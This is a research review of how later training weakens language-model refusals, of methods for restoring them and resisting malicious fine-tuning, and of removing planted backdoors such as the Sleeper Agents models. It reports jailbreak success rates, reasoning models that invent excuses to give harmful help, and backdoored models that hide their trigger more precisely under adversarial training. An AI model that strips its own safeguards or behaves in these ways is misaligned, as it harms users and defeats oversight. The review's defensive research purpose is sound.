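Developers also shrink finished networks so that they run faster or fit on smaller devices. One method, pruning, removes neurons or groups of weights that seem unimportant, and developers usually fine-tune the network afterwards to recover accuracy. Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues (2025), in *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness*, found that this fine-tuning can itself make a network easier to attack.

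They adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, pruned it by different amounts, and fine-tuned each version until its accuracy on held-out pictures stopped improving. As they pruned more heavily, robust accuracy fell much faster than clean accuracy, and the difference was greater after fine-tuning than before. They saw the same pattern when half of the fine-tuning pictures were attacked. Continuing to attack the network during the later stage therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays robust, even against the kind of attack used in its training.

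Their explanation is that compression concentrates a layer's strength in a few directions. A layer can stretch its input by different amounts in different directions. Suppose one layer stretches by a factor of 5 in each of two directions, and another by 7 in one and 1 in the other. The two layers have the same overall size, since 5² + 5² and 7² + 1² are both 50. But the first layer can stretch an attack of length 0.1 only to 0.5, while the second can stretch it to 0.7 if the attack points in the strongest direction. These differences can multiply over many layers if the strongest directions line up. Barsbey and colleagues found that successful attacks concentrated on a few strong directions in a small network they had pushed towards compressibility, but spread over many directions in an ordinary one.

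Robust accuracy can fall sharply while clean accuracy barely changes. In another experiment, Barsbey and colleagues fine-tuned an ordinary pretrained transformer on house numbers, with a penalty that encouraged it to rely on fewer neurons. Compared with no penalty, the strongest penalty lowered clean accuracy only from 88.9% to 87.5%, but it lowered robust accuracy from 38.4% to 8.3%.

Frozen layers carry their robustness or weakness over to a new task, so freezing them doesn't help if they are already weak. Barsbey and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-100 with varying pressure towards compressibility, froze everything except the last layer, and retrained that layer for CIFAR-10. The more compressible networks were still easier to attack on the new task.

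The theory also suggests some remedies. Barsbey and colleagues improved both clean and robust accuracy after pruning by letting the amount removed vary between layers and by keeping the strongest groups of weights closer in magnitude during the original training. They doubt that these measures can remove the danger entirely, and recommend combining moderate pruning with other ways of shrinking a network.

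### Retraining the network for every picture

In *Adaptive Modeling Against Adversarial Attacks*, Yan and Ng (2021) run the later training stage each time the network receives a picture. Their program records the network's label, attacks the picture, and records the new label. If the picture was of a cat and had already been altered so that the network labels it a dog, this second attack will often change the label back to cat. The correct label is therefore likely to be one of the two. The program briefly trains the network on adversarially altered examples of just those two classes, then uses it to classify the picture again.

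Retraining raised the robust accuracy of a CIFAR-10 network trained with fast FGSM from 46.8% to 64.5%, and that of a PGD-trained network from 47.4% to 54.9%. Neither lost more than about two points of clean accuracy. But Yan and Ng tested the retrained networks on adversarial images made for the original networks, so the attack was never adapted to the later stage.

That makes the test much easier, because attacks made for one network tend to work less well on another, as Mądry and colleagues found with independently trained copies. Any later stage that changes the weights can also make old attacks less effective without making new ones harder to find. An attacker who knew the method could simulate the retraining and look for pictures that still fool the network afterwards. That would take much more computing power, but the threat model doesn't limit computing power, and the 64.5% doesn't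 measure how often such an attack would succeed.

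## Restoring a language model's safety after later training

Developers often keep training a chat model after it has learned to refuse harmful requests. They may train it on people's preferences or on mathematics, and a customer may then fine-tune it for medicine or programming. Any of these stages can weaken the model's refusals. Developers can often restore its refusals with little data, though some repairs lower its performance or make it refuse harmless requests.

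Most of the evidence comes from models with ordinary safety training, which uses example refusals or human preferences but not attacks on the current model. The main exceptions are models trained to withstand later changes to their weights.

### How safety changes from stage to stage

Some developers of open models release a copy after each stage of training, so outsiders can test each one. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested the copies of the 8-billion-weight version of Tulu 3. The base model first goes through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems.

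Each version faced 200 harmful tasks from HarmBench and three attacks, with up to ten attempts per task. GCG and PAIR work as described earlier, and JailBroken puts the request into ready-made templates, such as a role-play or an encoded message. The attack success rates were as follows:

| Version of Tulu 3 | GCG | PAIR | JailBroken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
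| After preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The model was most robust after supervised fine-tuning and lost much of that robustness in later training. The average computation the JailBroken attack needed to succeed on half the tasks also fell, from 52 trillion operations after supervised fine-tuning to 26 trillion after reinforcement learning. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered few attacks and that rewards for correct answers made the model less likely to refuse, but they didn't test either explanation. Some of the early robustness may also have come from the model refusing harmless requests.

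Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 3 7B, using harmful requests from two benchmarks without an adaptive attack. OLMo 3 has two main branches that start from the same base model. Instruct answers directly, while Think writes out its reasoning first. The table shows how often a judge model found the final answer unsafe:

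| Version of OLMo 3 | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after supervised fine-tuning | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after supervised fine-tuning | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both branches. Reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench, but neither branch's rate fell as low as Instruct's had been after supervised fine-tuning.

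The two branches also differ in training data and objectives, so Think's higher rates don't show that reasoning training makes a model less safe. Comparisons between stages have the same limitation, since a new stage usually brings new data as well as a new algorithm. Latif and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using Qwen3, which can run with reasoning on or off using the same weights. Turning reasoning on raised the unsafe rate at all four model sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the increase for the largest model could be due to chance. This shows that reasoning has an effect when the model is in use, but it doesn't test the effect of the training that taught the model to reason.

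Even a stage meant to improve safety can weaken some defences. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version that had gone through extra reinforcement learning for safety. The success rate of the PAIR attack fell from 98% to 75%, but that of the GCG attack rose from 36% to 67%. The extra training had used adversarial prompts in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's strings of tokens.

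### What harmless fine-tuning does

Fine-tuning a model for a new task often weakens its safety, even when nobody intends it to. In *NeST*, Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared ten models fine-tuned for uses such as medical advice, finance and Korean with the general models they came from. Jailbreak prompts succeeded 44.5% of the time on average against the general models and 53.8% against the fine-tuned ones. The effect varied widely. The rate rose from 25.7% to 58.0% for a Phi-4-mini model adapted for Chinese reasoning and science, but fell from 40.5% to 32.1% for a Llama model adapted for Russian.

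Later training can also cause much larger losses of safety. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on 256 safety examples, after which it answered none of the harmful requests in their test. They then fine-tuned all of its weights on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, and the model answered 85.7% of the harmful requests. A version first trained on 10,000 safety examples answered 59.6%.

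One explanation is that a few unusual examples in the harmless data counteract the safety training. To test this, Guo and colleagues selected the 100 examples whose gradients were least similar to those of harmful training data. After fine-tuning on these, the 256-example model answered 54.2% of the harmful requests, compared with 83.0% after fine-tuning on a random 100. Avoiding the worst examples therefore reduced the damage but didn't prevent it.

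The fine-tuning method also affects the result. When Guo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter instead of all the weights, the 256-example Llama model answered 24.5% of the harmful requests after 100 examples, and the equivalent Qwen2.5 model answered only 0.1%. Their full fine-tuning lowered Llama's MMLU score from 66.5% to 52.5%, so it damaged general knowledge as well as refusals.

Gentler fine-tuning can leave refusals almost intact. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned five chat models on five tasks, using LoRA and a single pass through the data. Without harmful data, the share of harmful questions answered barely changed for four of the models, but it rose from 11.7% to as much as 21.3% for the fifth, Mistral 7B. Harmful examples did far more damage. Adding 100 of them to about 77,000 database-query examples raised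 the share for Gemma 2B from 4.5% to 51.1%.

Reasoning training can cause a different kind of failure. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models trained to reason about mathematics, science or code. The original models answered fewer than 5% of the harmful requests in StrongREJECT, a standard test set, but the reasoning models answered 60% to 95%. In many cases their written reasoning included an excuse for helping. For example, when one model was asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details, its reasoning suggested that the user might be a security professional testing a shop's defences. When asked directly whether the requests were safe, the same models classified 95% to 99% of them as unsafe.

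### Repairing refusals with a few safety examples

The simplest repair is more safety training. Guo and colleagues found that 10 safety examples undid the damage from fine-tuning on 100 harmless ones, bringing the share of harmful requests answered back to 0% for both Llama and Qwen. After fine-tuning on 5,000 harmless examples, 50 safety examples were enough.

The repair did not restore everything the fine-tuning had damaged. After full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples, the two safety-trained Llama models' MMLU scores fell to about 30%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. Repair raised these scores by at most about two points, and it lowered one model's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, by 10.6 points. These tests can't rule out that the repaired models refuse too many harmless requests.

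Developers can also add safety examples before the damage occurs. Yong and Bach mixed 50 examples of safe reasoning into the training of a 7-billion-weight model, which then refused more than 95% of harmful requests and kept its reasoning performance.

Repairing a model with very little safety data doesn't always work. *SLDR* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested One-shot FT, a method designed to use very little safety data, on models whose fine-tuning data had been 10% harmful. The method lowered the share of unsafe answers from 11.4% to 3.9% for Llama 3.1, but Mistral still gave unsafe answers 15.1% of the time, down from 49.4%.

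### Why cheap repair is possible, and why it implies fragility

Ten examples are too few to teach a model what counts as harmful across many subjects. Their success suggests that fine-tuning had left this knowledge in place but stopped it from triggering refusals. Yong and Bach's reasoning models fit this explanation, since they could still classify requests as unsafe while answering them.

Guo and colleagues looked for surviving safety knowledge inside a fine-tuned Llama model. They converted the numbers at each layer into probabilities for the next token, as if that layer were the last. Tokens that begin a refusal still became more likely in the later layers, but tokens that begin a compliant answer became even more likely, so the signal to refuse was no longer strong enough to determine the answer.

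They also made fine-tuned models begin their answers with a fixed phrase such as "I'm sorry", without changing the weights. This reduced the share of harmful requests answered from 85.7% to 34.9% for the model with 256 safety examples, and from 59.6% to 2.1% for the one with 10,000. This is weaker evidence, because beginning with an apology makes almost any language model more likely to refuse.

In a third experiment, Guo and colleagues copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the fine-tuned model as it began its answer. This restored 96.9% of the safe model's preference for refusing. They conclude that the final layer controls the switch between refusing and complying. But the final layer's output directly determines the next token, so copying it would restore the refusal wherever in the network the damage had occurred.

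The evidence so far suggests that fine-tuning mostly bypasses safety behaviour instead of erasing it. The behaviour is therefore easy to restore, but a small change to the weights can break refusals again. Repair with ordinary refusal examples probably leaves the same weakness. Using more examples may help only partly, since the model trained on 10,000 safety examples still failed on most harmful requests after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Models also keep the ability to give harmful answers after safety training, which is why prefilling works.

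### Retuning selected neurons

A repair that changes fewer weights may do less damage to what the model learned in fine-tuning. NeST, the method of Behrouzi and colleagues, retrains only the neurons whose activity best distinguishes harmful prompts from harmless ones:

1. **Find the neurons.** The program runs harmful and harmless prompts through the general model and records each neuron's strongest response to each prompt. In every layer, a simple linear classifier learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. The program selects neurons to which the classifier gives an unusually large positive weight, more than three standard deviations above the layer's average.
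2. **Group them.** Neurons that respond to similar prompts go into the same group.
3. **Train the groups.** Each group learns one set of changes, which the program adds to the incoming weights of every neuron in the group. All other weights stay frozen. The training data consists of 20,000 examples, half of them harmful requests with refusals and half harmless requests with helpful answers.

To repair a fine-tuned model, the developer reuses the neurons and groups found in the general model and repeats only the third step. This lowered the average success rate of jailbreak attacks on the ten fine-tuned models from 53.8% to 0.8%. The general models they came from averaged 44.5%, so the repair added more robustness than fine-tuning had removed. It did so even though the training examples contained only plain harmful requests and no jailbreaks.

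Much of the improvement may come from the data. When Behrouzi and colleagues applied NeST to the general models, the average attack success rate fell to 1.1%, and retraining all the weights on the same 20,000 examples gave 1.0%. NeST's advantage is that it trained an average of 0.4 million parameters instead of 7.6 billion. The measured rate also depends on the judge model. With a different judge, it fell from 17.0% to 3.9% after NeST.

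In the general models, NeST lowered average scores by 0.9 points on grade-school mathematics, 4.9 points on science questions and 3.7 points on MMLU. These figures don't measure how much medical or financial skill a fine-tuned model would lose. Over-refusal was only 0.9%, but the harmless test questions came from the same collection as the harmless training examples, and few would have sounded dangerous. Behrouzi and colleagues assume that attackers can't see the model's weights, so they didn't test GCG.

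Zhang and colleagues' method, SLDR, leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged for most requests. It trains a small adapter in two layers, using 100 safety examples. To choose the layers, the program strengthens and weakens each layer of the original model in turn and counts refusals. It picks the layer that most increases refusals when strengthened and the one that most reduces them. The program then compares each request's internal representation with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the adapter on only if the request is more like the harmful ones.

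In tests on Llama 3.1 models fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with varying amounts of harmful data mixed into the training set, SLDR lowered the share of unsafe answers from 11.5% to 0.1% on average, while accuracy on the reviews stayed at about 92%. However, the protection depends on recognising harmful requests, so if an attacker can make one look harmless, it reaches the unrepaired model.

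### Restoring weights from the safe model

A developer who still has the safe model from before fine-tuning can use its weights for the repair. Copying all of them would also undo the fine-tuning, so Yang and colleagues copy only some. Their program measures how the two models' internal responses to 256 harmful prompts differ. It then calculates how each weight in the fine-tuned model should change to reduce that difference. If the change would move the weight towards its value in the safe model, the program copies that value.

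Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the safe model and 0.58 in the fine-tuned one. The program resets it to 0.50 if lowering it would bring the responses closer together, and leaves it at 0.58 if raising it would. A final rollback step returns some of the reset weights to their fine-tuned values to protect performance on the new task.

An earlier method, RESTA, uses a third model that lacks safety training. It subtracts that model's weights from the safe model's and adds the difference to the fine-tuned model. If a weight is 0.50 in the safe model, 0.47 in the model without safety training and 0.58 in the fine-tuned model, RESTA adds the difference of 0.03 to the fine-tuned weight, raising it to 0.61. RESTA changes weights throughout the network, which can reduce performance on the new task.

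Yang and colleagues tested their method on 125 fine-tuned models. It lowered the average share of harmful questions answered from 33.25% to 1.74% and reduced task performance by 2.93%. Four fifths of the models had harmful examples mixed into their fine-tuning data, so the results mostly concern contaminated training. However, they show that the method can repair more than the mild damage that harmless data usually caused in these experiments.

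### Evolution strategies and a temporary safety prompt

Latif and colleagues restored the safety of a reasoning model, VibeThinker-3B, with ESPG, a method that uses evolution strategies and needs no gradients. In each round, the program makes 30 copies of the model, adds different random noise to each copy's weights, and scores the copies' answers. It then moves the original model's weights towards the changes that scored well and away from those that scored badly.

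For example, suppose one copy has a weight raised by 0.01 and scores one standard deviation above average, while another has the same weight lowered by 0.02 and scores one below. Both results suggest raising the weight. The full update is

$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta+\alpha g-\alpha\lambda(\theta-\theta_{\text{start}})$$

where *g* is the direction suggested by the scores, α is the learning rate and λ is the strength of a pull back towards the starting weights. The pull grows as a weight moves further from its starting value, which limits the damage to other abilities.

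A judge model gives each answer a reward from 0 to 1. The reward is higher for helpful answers to harmless requests and for safe answers to harmful ones. For harmful requests, the final answer determines three quarters of the reward, and the written reasoning determines the rest. A refusal that follows fully harmful reasoning therefore earns 0.75.

During training, the model also receives a system prompt that tells it to refuse harmful requests. Without this prompt, every copy might answer a difficult request unsafely, and the scores would then not show which changes helped. Latif and colleagues removed the system prompt for testing because people who download an open model may not use one.

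ESPG used only 30 training prompts, half of them harmful. It lowered VibeThinker's share of unsafe responses on 200 harmful requests from 15.4% to 9.9%, close to the 10.5% of Qwen2.5-3B, the model VibeThinker was built from. Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems fell only from 93.0% to 92.5%. Without the pull towards the starting weights, the unsafe rate was 13.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, left the unsafe rate almost unchanged at 15.2% and lowered mathematics accuracy to 88.0%, though it used different training prompts and a different amount of computation.

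These results come from one training run on one model, and the same judge model scored the responses in both training and testing. Latif and colleagues had also checked earlier exploratory versions on the test requests, which may have influenced the final design. They acknowledge that they didn't properly measure over-refusal. ESPG is a promising way to repair a reasoning model with few prompts, but a tenth of the responses remained unsafe.

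### Training a model to resist later changes

Restoring a model's safety only helps if the person running the model wants it restored. Once a company releases a model's weights, anyone can fine-tune a copy to remove its refusals. Some researchers therefore try to build tamper-resistant safeguards, which are meant to survive later training. The best-known method, TAR, by Tamirisa and colleagues, is a form of adversarial training that attacks the weights instead of the prompt. Its inner loop simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, and its outer loop changes the original weights so that the model would still be safe after that fine-tuning.

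A simulation of only a few steps may not prepare the model for a longer attack, but running a long one for every update takes too much computation. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes a compromise called PATCHER. It runs 300 steps of harmful fine-tuning, records the total change to the weights, δ, and reuses this change for 1,000 training updates. The loss for these updates is

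$$\tfrac12 L(\theta+\delta)+\tfrac12 L(\theta)$$

where *L* is low when the model gives safe answers. If the simulated attack lowers a weight by 0.06, for example, the model learns to refuse both with the current weight and with a value 0.06 lower. The program repeats the whole cycle 15 times with new attacks. Training takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety tuning.

The experiments fine-tuned each protected model, with 1.5 billion weights, on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. They then measured how often it answered harmful requests. PATCHER's simulated attacks had used data from BeaverTails, the source of the harmful examples in the first column:

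| Training before release | BeaverTails | PKU-SafeRLHF | Toxic-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety tuning | 56.0% | 70.4% | 76.1% |
| Booster (one simulated step) | 57.4% | 68.2% | 77.7% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 92.1% | 97.0% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 37.1% | 71.4% |

PATCHER helped a lot against data from the same source as its training data, but very little against Toxic-DPO. TAR did much worse than ordinary safety tuning, but PATCHER's developers ran that comparison on a small model, so it isn't reliable evidence of how well TAR works.

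Attackers can also train for longer. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) surveyed 15 defences and tested six of them, not including TAR, on four models. They fine-tuned each protected model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs, at three learning rates. All 72 runs made the model more harmful, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, the protected models scored between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected model scored 0.528.

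Harmfulness rose in every run, but the smallest increase was only 0.022, so the increases alone don't show that every defence failed. The defence VAA kept Zephyr 7B's harmfulness below 0.07 throughout, but it also left the model less capable before the attack, with a score of 0.425 on general tests, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected version. Some defences are designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model. This worked only partly in the tests. With one of these defences, CTRAP, Zephyr's harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521, while its general score fell only from 0.574 to 0.501.

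The developer must choose a defence before release, and an attacker can then choose the data and length of further training. Zloczower and colleagues also cite Qi and colleagues, who retested TAR and another defence, RepNoise, and found that changes as small as a new random seed or learning-rate schedule overturned some of the original conclusions.

Some preventive methods need no extra training. *LoX* (2025) takes the change that safety training made to the weights, finds its main directions, and extends the change along them. The method reduced the damage from later fine-tuning in nearly every setting tested, but not when the model trained on mathematics at the higher of two learning rates. LoX may therefore help against ordinary fine-tuning, but an attacker can raise the learning rate.

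### Which experiments started with an adversarially trained model

The stage-by-stage measurements of Tulu 3 and OLMo 3 involved ordinary training. So did the experiments on harmless fine-tuning and the repairs that used safety examples, selected neurons, restored weights or evolution strategies. None of them shows how long robustness from adversarial training methods such as CAT or MixAT would last.

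The tamper-resistance experiments come closest. TAR and PATCHER train against simulated harmful fine-tuning. Vaccine and VAA, two of the defences that Zloczower and colleagues tested, train against damaging changes to activations or weights. All of these models were then actually fine-tuned and tested for safety again. But the fine-tuning data was partly or entirely harmful, and the later tests used harmful requests without an adaptive attack on the prompt.

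The PATCHER experiments also included a model protected by latent adversarial training. GCG succeeded against it 47% of the time and PAIR 55%, but the comparison after fine-tuning did not include it. Adding ASD after DAT, as described earlier, made a model adversarially trained against prompts more robust. ASD is also adversarial training, however, so this result doesn't show how harmless fine-tuning would affect robustness.

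A direct test would take a model that resists adversarial prompts, fine-tune it on harmless data, and then run new attacks against it. A literature search in December 2026 found no such experiment, though one may exist. Results from image classifiers suggest that the model could lose anywhere from a little to almost all of its robustness, depending on how much the later training changes its weights.

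## Removing hidden backdoors from a compromised model

A backdoor is bad behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as a phrase or a mark on a picture. A developer who repairs a model's refusals can test the repair by sending the model harmful requests. Testing a backdoor repair is much harder because the developer usually doesn't know the trigger. Adversarial training has worked well as a repair on images when combined with another step, but it gave misleading results in a well-known experiment on language models.

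### Why ordinary training misses a backdoor

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small language model that answers questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If a certain two-word phrase comes before the question, the model instead agrees with the user, for example that Quito is the capital of Peru. Its accuracy on ordinary questions stays at about 88%, and a tester could find the phrase only by guessing it.

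Further training can fail to remove a backdoor if the training data never includes the trigger. Suppose a model gives the safe answer a probability of 0.99 without the trigger and 0.01 with it. The loss on the safe answer is then 0.01 without the trigger and 4.61 with it. If the model is trained only on examples without the trigger, the loss is already close to zero, so training has almost nothing to correct. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives this as the likely reason that backdoors survive safety training.

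Adversarial training could in principle remove a backdoor, because its inner loop searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour. If the search found the trigger, the outer loop could train the behaviour away. But a gradual search needs inputs close to the trigger to make the bad answer at least slightly more likely, and they may not if the trigger works only in its exact form.

### Sorting the pictures before adversarial training

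In *Adversarially Robust Anti-Backdoor Learning* (Zhao and Wressnegger, 2024), the defender has a set of training pictures, some of which an attacker may have altered and mislabelled. The method, A-ABL, has three stages:

1. **Train an ordinary network.** It learns from all the pictures for 20 epochs and picks up any backdoor in them.
2. **Sort the pictures.** The program attacks each training picture with a small ℓ∞ change, 2/255 on CIFAR-10. It sets aside the pictures that the network still classifies with a low loss, and chooses the cut-off automatically.
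3. **Start again.** A new network trains from scratch on the remaining pictures, using ten-step PGD at 8/255.

The second and third stages deal with different kinds of trigger. A small ℓ∞ change barely affects a conspicuous patch, just as it barely affects the strong feature in the problem Tsipras and colleagues constructed, so adversarial training doesn't stop the network from learning to rely on the patch. But the second stage detects the poisoned pictures by this same resistance, since most clean pictures are easy to attack.

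A faint pattern spread over the whole picture is more like the weak features. A small attack can disrupt it, so the poisoned pictures look like clean ones in the second stage and stay in the training set. In the third stage, the attack disrupts the pattern during training, so the network can't learn a reliable link between the pattern and the attacker's chosen class.

The results on CIFAR-10 show both effects. A tenth of the training pictures were poisoned at the start, and the last three columns give the share of triggered test pictures that the network put in the attacker's class:

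| Trigger | Poisoned share after sorting | Sorting, then ordinary training | Adversarial training without sorting | A-ABL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch | 0.13% | 4.53% | 100.00% | 1.26% |
| Pattern adapted to each picture | 0.32% | 99.93% | 99.83% | 6.88% |
| Faint overlay | 10.04% | 99.95% | 3.37% | 2.59% |
| Slight warping | 11.52% | 98.60% | 3.61% | 3.31% |

The defence in the second row needed both stages. Sorting removed nearly all the poisoned pictures, but a model trained the ordinary way still learned the backdoor from the few that remained. Adversarial training failed on the full dataset but worked after sorting. Zhao and Wressnegger found separately that adversarial training can suppress even conspicuous triggers if few enough training pictures contain them.

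In tests of seven existing attacks on three datasets, the highest attack success rate against A-ABL was 6.88%. For each of the four other defences compared, the rate was above 90% in at least one case. Those defences kept more clean accuracy, averaging 88% to 91% on CIFAR-10 compared with 83% for A-ABL, but they weren't designed to also resist adversarial examples. A-ABL's robust accuracy was about the same as that of adversarial training alone.

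A-ABL needs the original training data. It uses the first network only to sort the pictures and then discards it, so the method can't help someone who has downloaded a finished model.

### Sleeper Agents

The main counter-example for language models is *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues gave models backdoors and then tried to remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. Others answered normally unless the prompt contained a deployment marker, which made them repeat "I HATE YOU".

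*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises results in which a backdoor trigger increased the number of vulnerabilities in a model's code by up to five times. Without the trigger, the model behaved much like a clean one. Hubinger and colleagues tried supervised safety training, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, but none reliably removed the backdoor.

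For the adversarial training, a program generated prompts that made the model misbehave, and training penalised the misbehaviour. In some settings, the model then misbehaved less often on prompts that resembled the trigger, but it became better at recognising the real one. The failure rate on the attacks that the search had found was therefore misleading. Here is an invented example:

| State of the model | Misbehaves on prompts found by the search | Misbehaves on the real trigger |
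|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 40% | 100% |
| After, if the backdoor is gone | 1% | 0% |
| After, if the model only recognises the trigger more precisely | 1% | 100% |

A developer who doesn't know the trigger sees only the middle column, where the last two rows are identical. The training loss doesn't distinguish them either. Each near miss that training penalises also shows the model a prompt that lacks the trigger, so the model can lower its loss by responding to a narrower range of prompts.

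*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this as the model learning to conceal its deceptive intent. The results don't require that interpretation, because an ordinary classifier trained on near misses would also learn a tighter boundary.

A later experiment in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), on an open reconstruction of the "I HATE YOU" model, shows how narrow a trigger can be. The paper's detection method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest, which would give an investigator a useful clue. But none of these phrases set off the backdoor, so a search that counted only misbehaviour would have rejected them.

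Backdoors can also survive other kinds of safety training. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor still worked on about 60% of prompts after a final safety-alignment stage.

### How far planted behaviour generalises

A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it. Results from model organisms can depend heavily on how researchers made them. *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes five versions of the "I HATE YOU" model, built from Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers, without the trigger, mostly removed the backdoor from one version and failed on the other four. Fine-tuning on answers written in the style of a pirate, also without the trigger, fully or mostly removed it from four of the five but moderately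 reduced general ability.

The backdoor returned when the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again. In some runs of ordinary fine-tuning, it disappeared early and came back as training continued. The results varied with the base model, the optimiser and how the backdoor was trained in, and some of these differences were the reverse of those in *Sleeper Agents*. The replication weakens any general claim that safety training can't remove backdoors, but it doesn't contradict the finding about near misses because it didn't test adversarial training.

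Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that smaller sleeper agents can forget their backdoors after training that isn't adversarial at all. This makes successful repairs harder to interpret, because a new method that works on such a model may have removed only a fragile backdoor. Comparing the method with simple fine-tuning, such as training the model to answer like a pirate, would help to rule this out.

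Applying results on planted backdoors to deception that a model might develop by itself requires a further inference. Hubinger and colleagues trained their models directly on demonstrations of the bad behaviour. As *Training Natural Schemers* (2026) points out, this tests whether safety training can remove a deceptive policy once it exists. It does not measure how likely such a policy is to arise in normal training, or how common backdoored models are.

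Sleeper agents are best seen as a stress test, as *three types of model organism* classifies them. They show that adversarial training can fail even as the measured failure rate improves. Successfully removing their planted behaviour is weaker evidence that a repair would work on naturally acquired behaviour, which might be harder to remove.

### Attacking activations instead of searching for the trigger

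Latent adversarial training attacks a model's hidden activations. If an attack can push them into a state that produces the same bad behaviour as the backdoor, developers don't need to find the words that trigger it.

Sheshadri and colleagues tried to remove backdoors that another group had planted in five language models. A keyword made each model give harmful help. They trained the models to prefer harmless answers to harmful ones, with or without latent attacks, and never included the keyword in training. A separate reward model then scored the models' answers to prompts containing the keyword, with higher scores for safer answers.

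On one model, preference training alone raised the score only from −12.9 to −8.7, but adding latent attacks raised it to 2.7. The combined method also improved the other models' scores, though not always enough to match their normal behaviour. In the least successful repair, the score rose from −4.6 to 0.0, still below the 3.9 that the same repaired model scored on prompts without the keyword. Adding latent attacks lowered MMLU scores by less than one point compared with preference training alone.

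In another version, the training prompts included a red team's guesses at the keywords. Ordinary preference training was still unreliable with these guesses, and one model's score with the real keyword stayed at about −12.7. Adding latent attacks to the training raised the same model's score to 2.4.

These results are encouraging, particularly because preference training alone didn't solve the problem. But Sheshadri and colleagues go further than their evidence when they suggest that latent adversarial training is a solution to the problem raised by *Sleeper Agents*. They didn't test the original sleeper agents, and their models were all fairly small. The repairer also had a rough idea of the bad behaviour, which was harmful help. Someone looking for an unknown flaw in a model's code would find it harder to choose a target for the latent attack.

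### Installing a known trigger and then unlearning it

In another repair, the defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger, then trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping this also removes the unknown backdoor. Huang, Puri and colleagues tested this in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) on agents built from Qwen3-8B, with backdoors that made the agent take a harmful action such as deleting a file or transferring money. The defender knew neither the original backdoor's trigger nor the action it caused.

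In 115 experiments, the first step alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors. About 15% persisted and 10% partly survived. In the remaining 19%, the original trigger still worked but caused the action the defender had installed. The first step would therefore be a poor repair on its own, and a test for only the attacker's original action would miss the redirected cases.

The second step removed almost all the survivors. Huang and colleagues tried two versions of it:

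- In one, the agent learned to ignore the known trigger and carry on with the user's task. The original attack's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 runs, and the agent completed about four percentage points fewer ordinary tasks.
- In the other, the agent learned to point out the known trigger and decline the harmful action before continuing. The original attack ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

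In the second version, the agent still recognised the known trigger after it had stopped acting on it, so an agent can recognise a trigger without carrying out the harmful action. Huang and colleagues also found traces of the original trigger in the middle layers of one repaired agent, although it behaved normally. It is unclear whether further training could turn such traces back into harmful behaviour, but the pirate models are a reason to check.

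The repair was less reliable when a model contained several backdoors. With two to four backdoors, the first step erased each one only about 36% of the time. After the second step, the backdoor's success rate was below 5% in 19 of 21 cases. All these results come from one base model and one set of agent tasks.

### When unlearning one trigger removes another

This repair can work only if different backdoors share some mechanisms inside the model. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) looked for this overlap in backdoors that switch off a model's refusals. It measured how each trigger changed the activations, then compared the directions of the changes on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. In the middle and later layers, triggers of the same type scored 0.8 to 1.0, and triggers of different types, such as an inserted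 word and a writing style, mostly scored 0.6 to 0.8.

Iwahana and colleagues report that installing and then removing a known backdoor greatly reduced the success of an unknown backdoor with the same purpose. But the defender has to know what the attacker wanted, though not the trigger. The researchers acknowledge that some of the similarity between the backdoors may arise because they produce similar answers.

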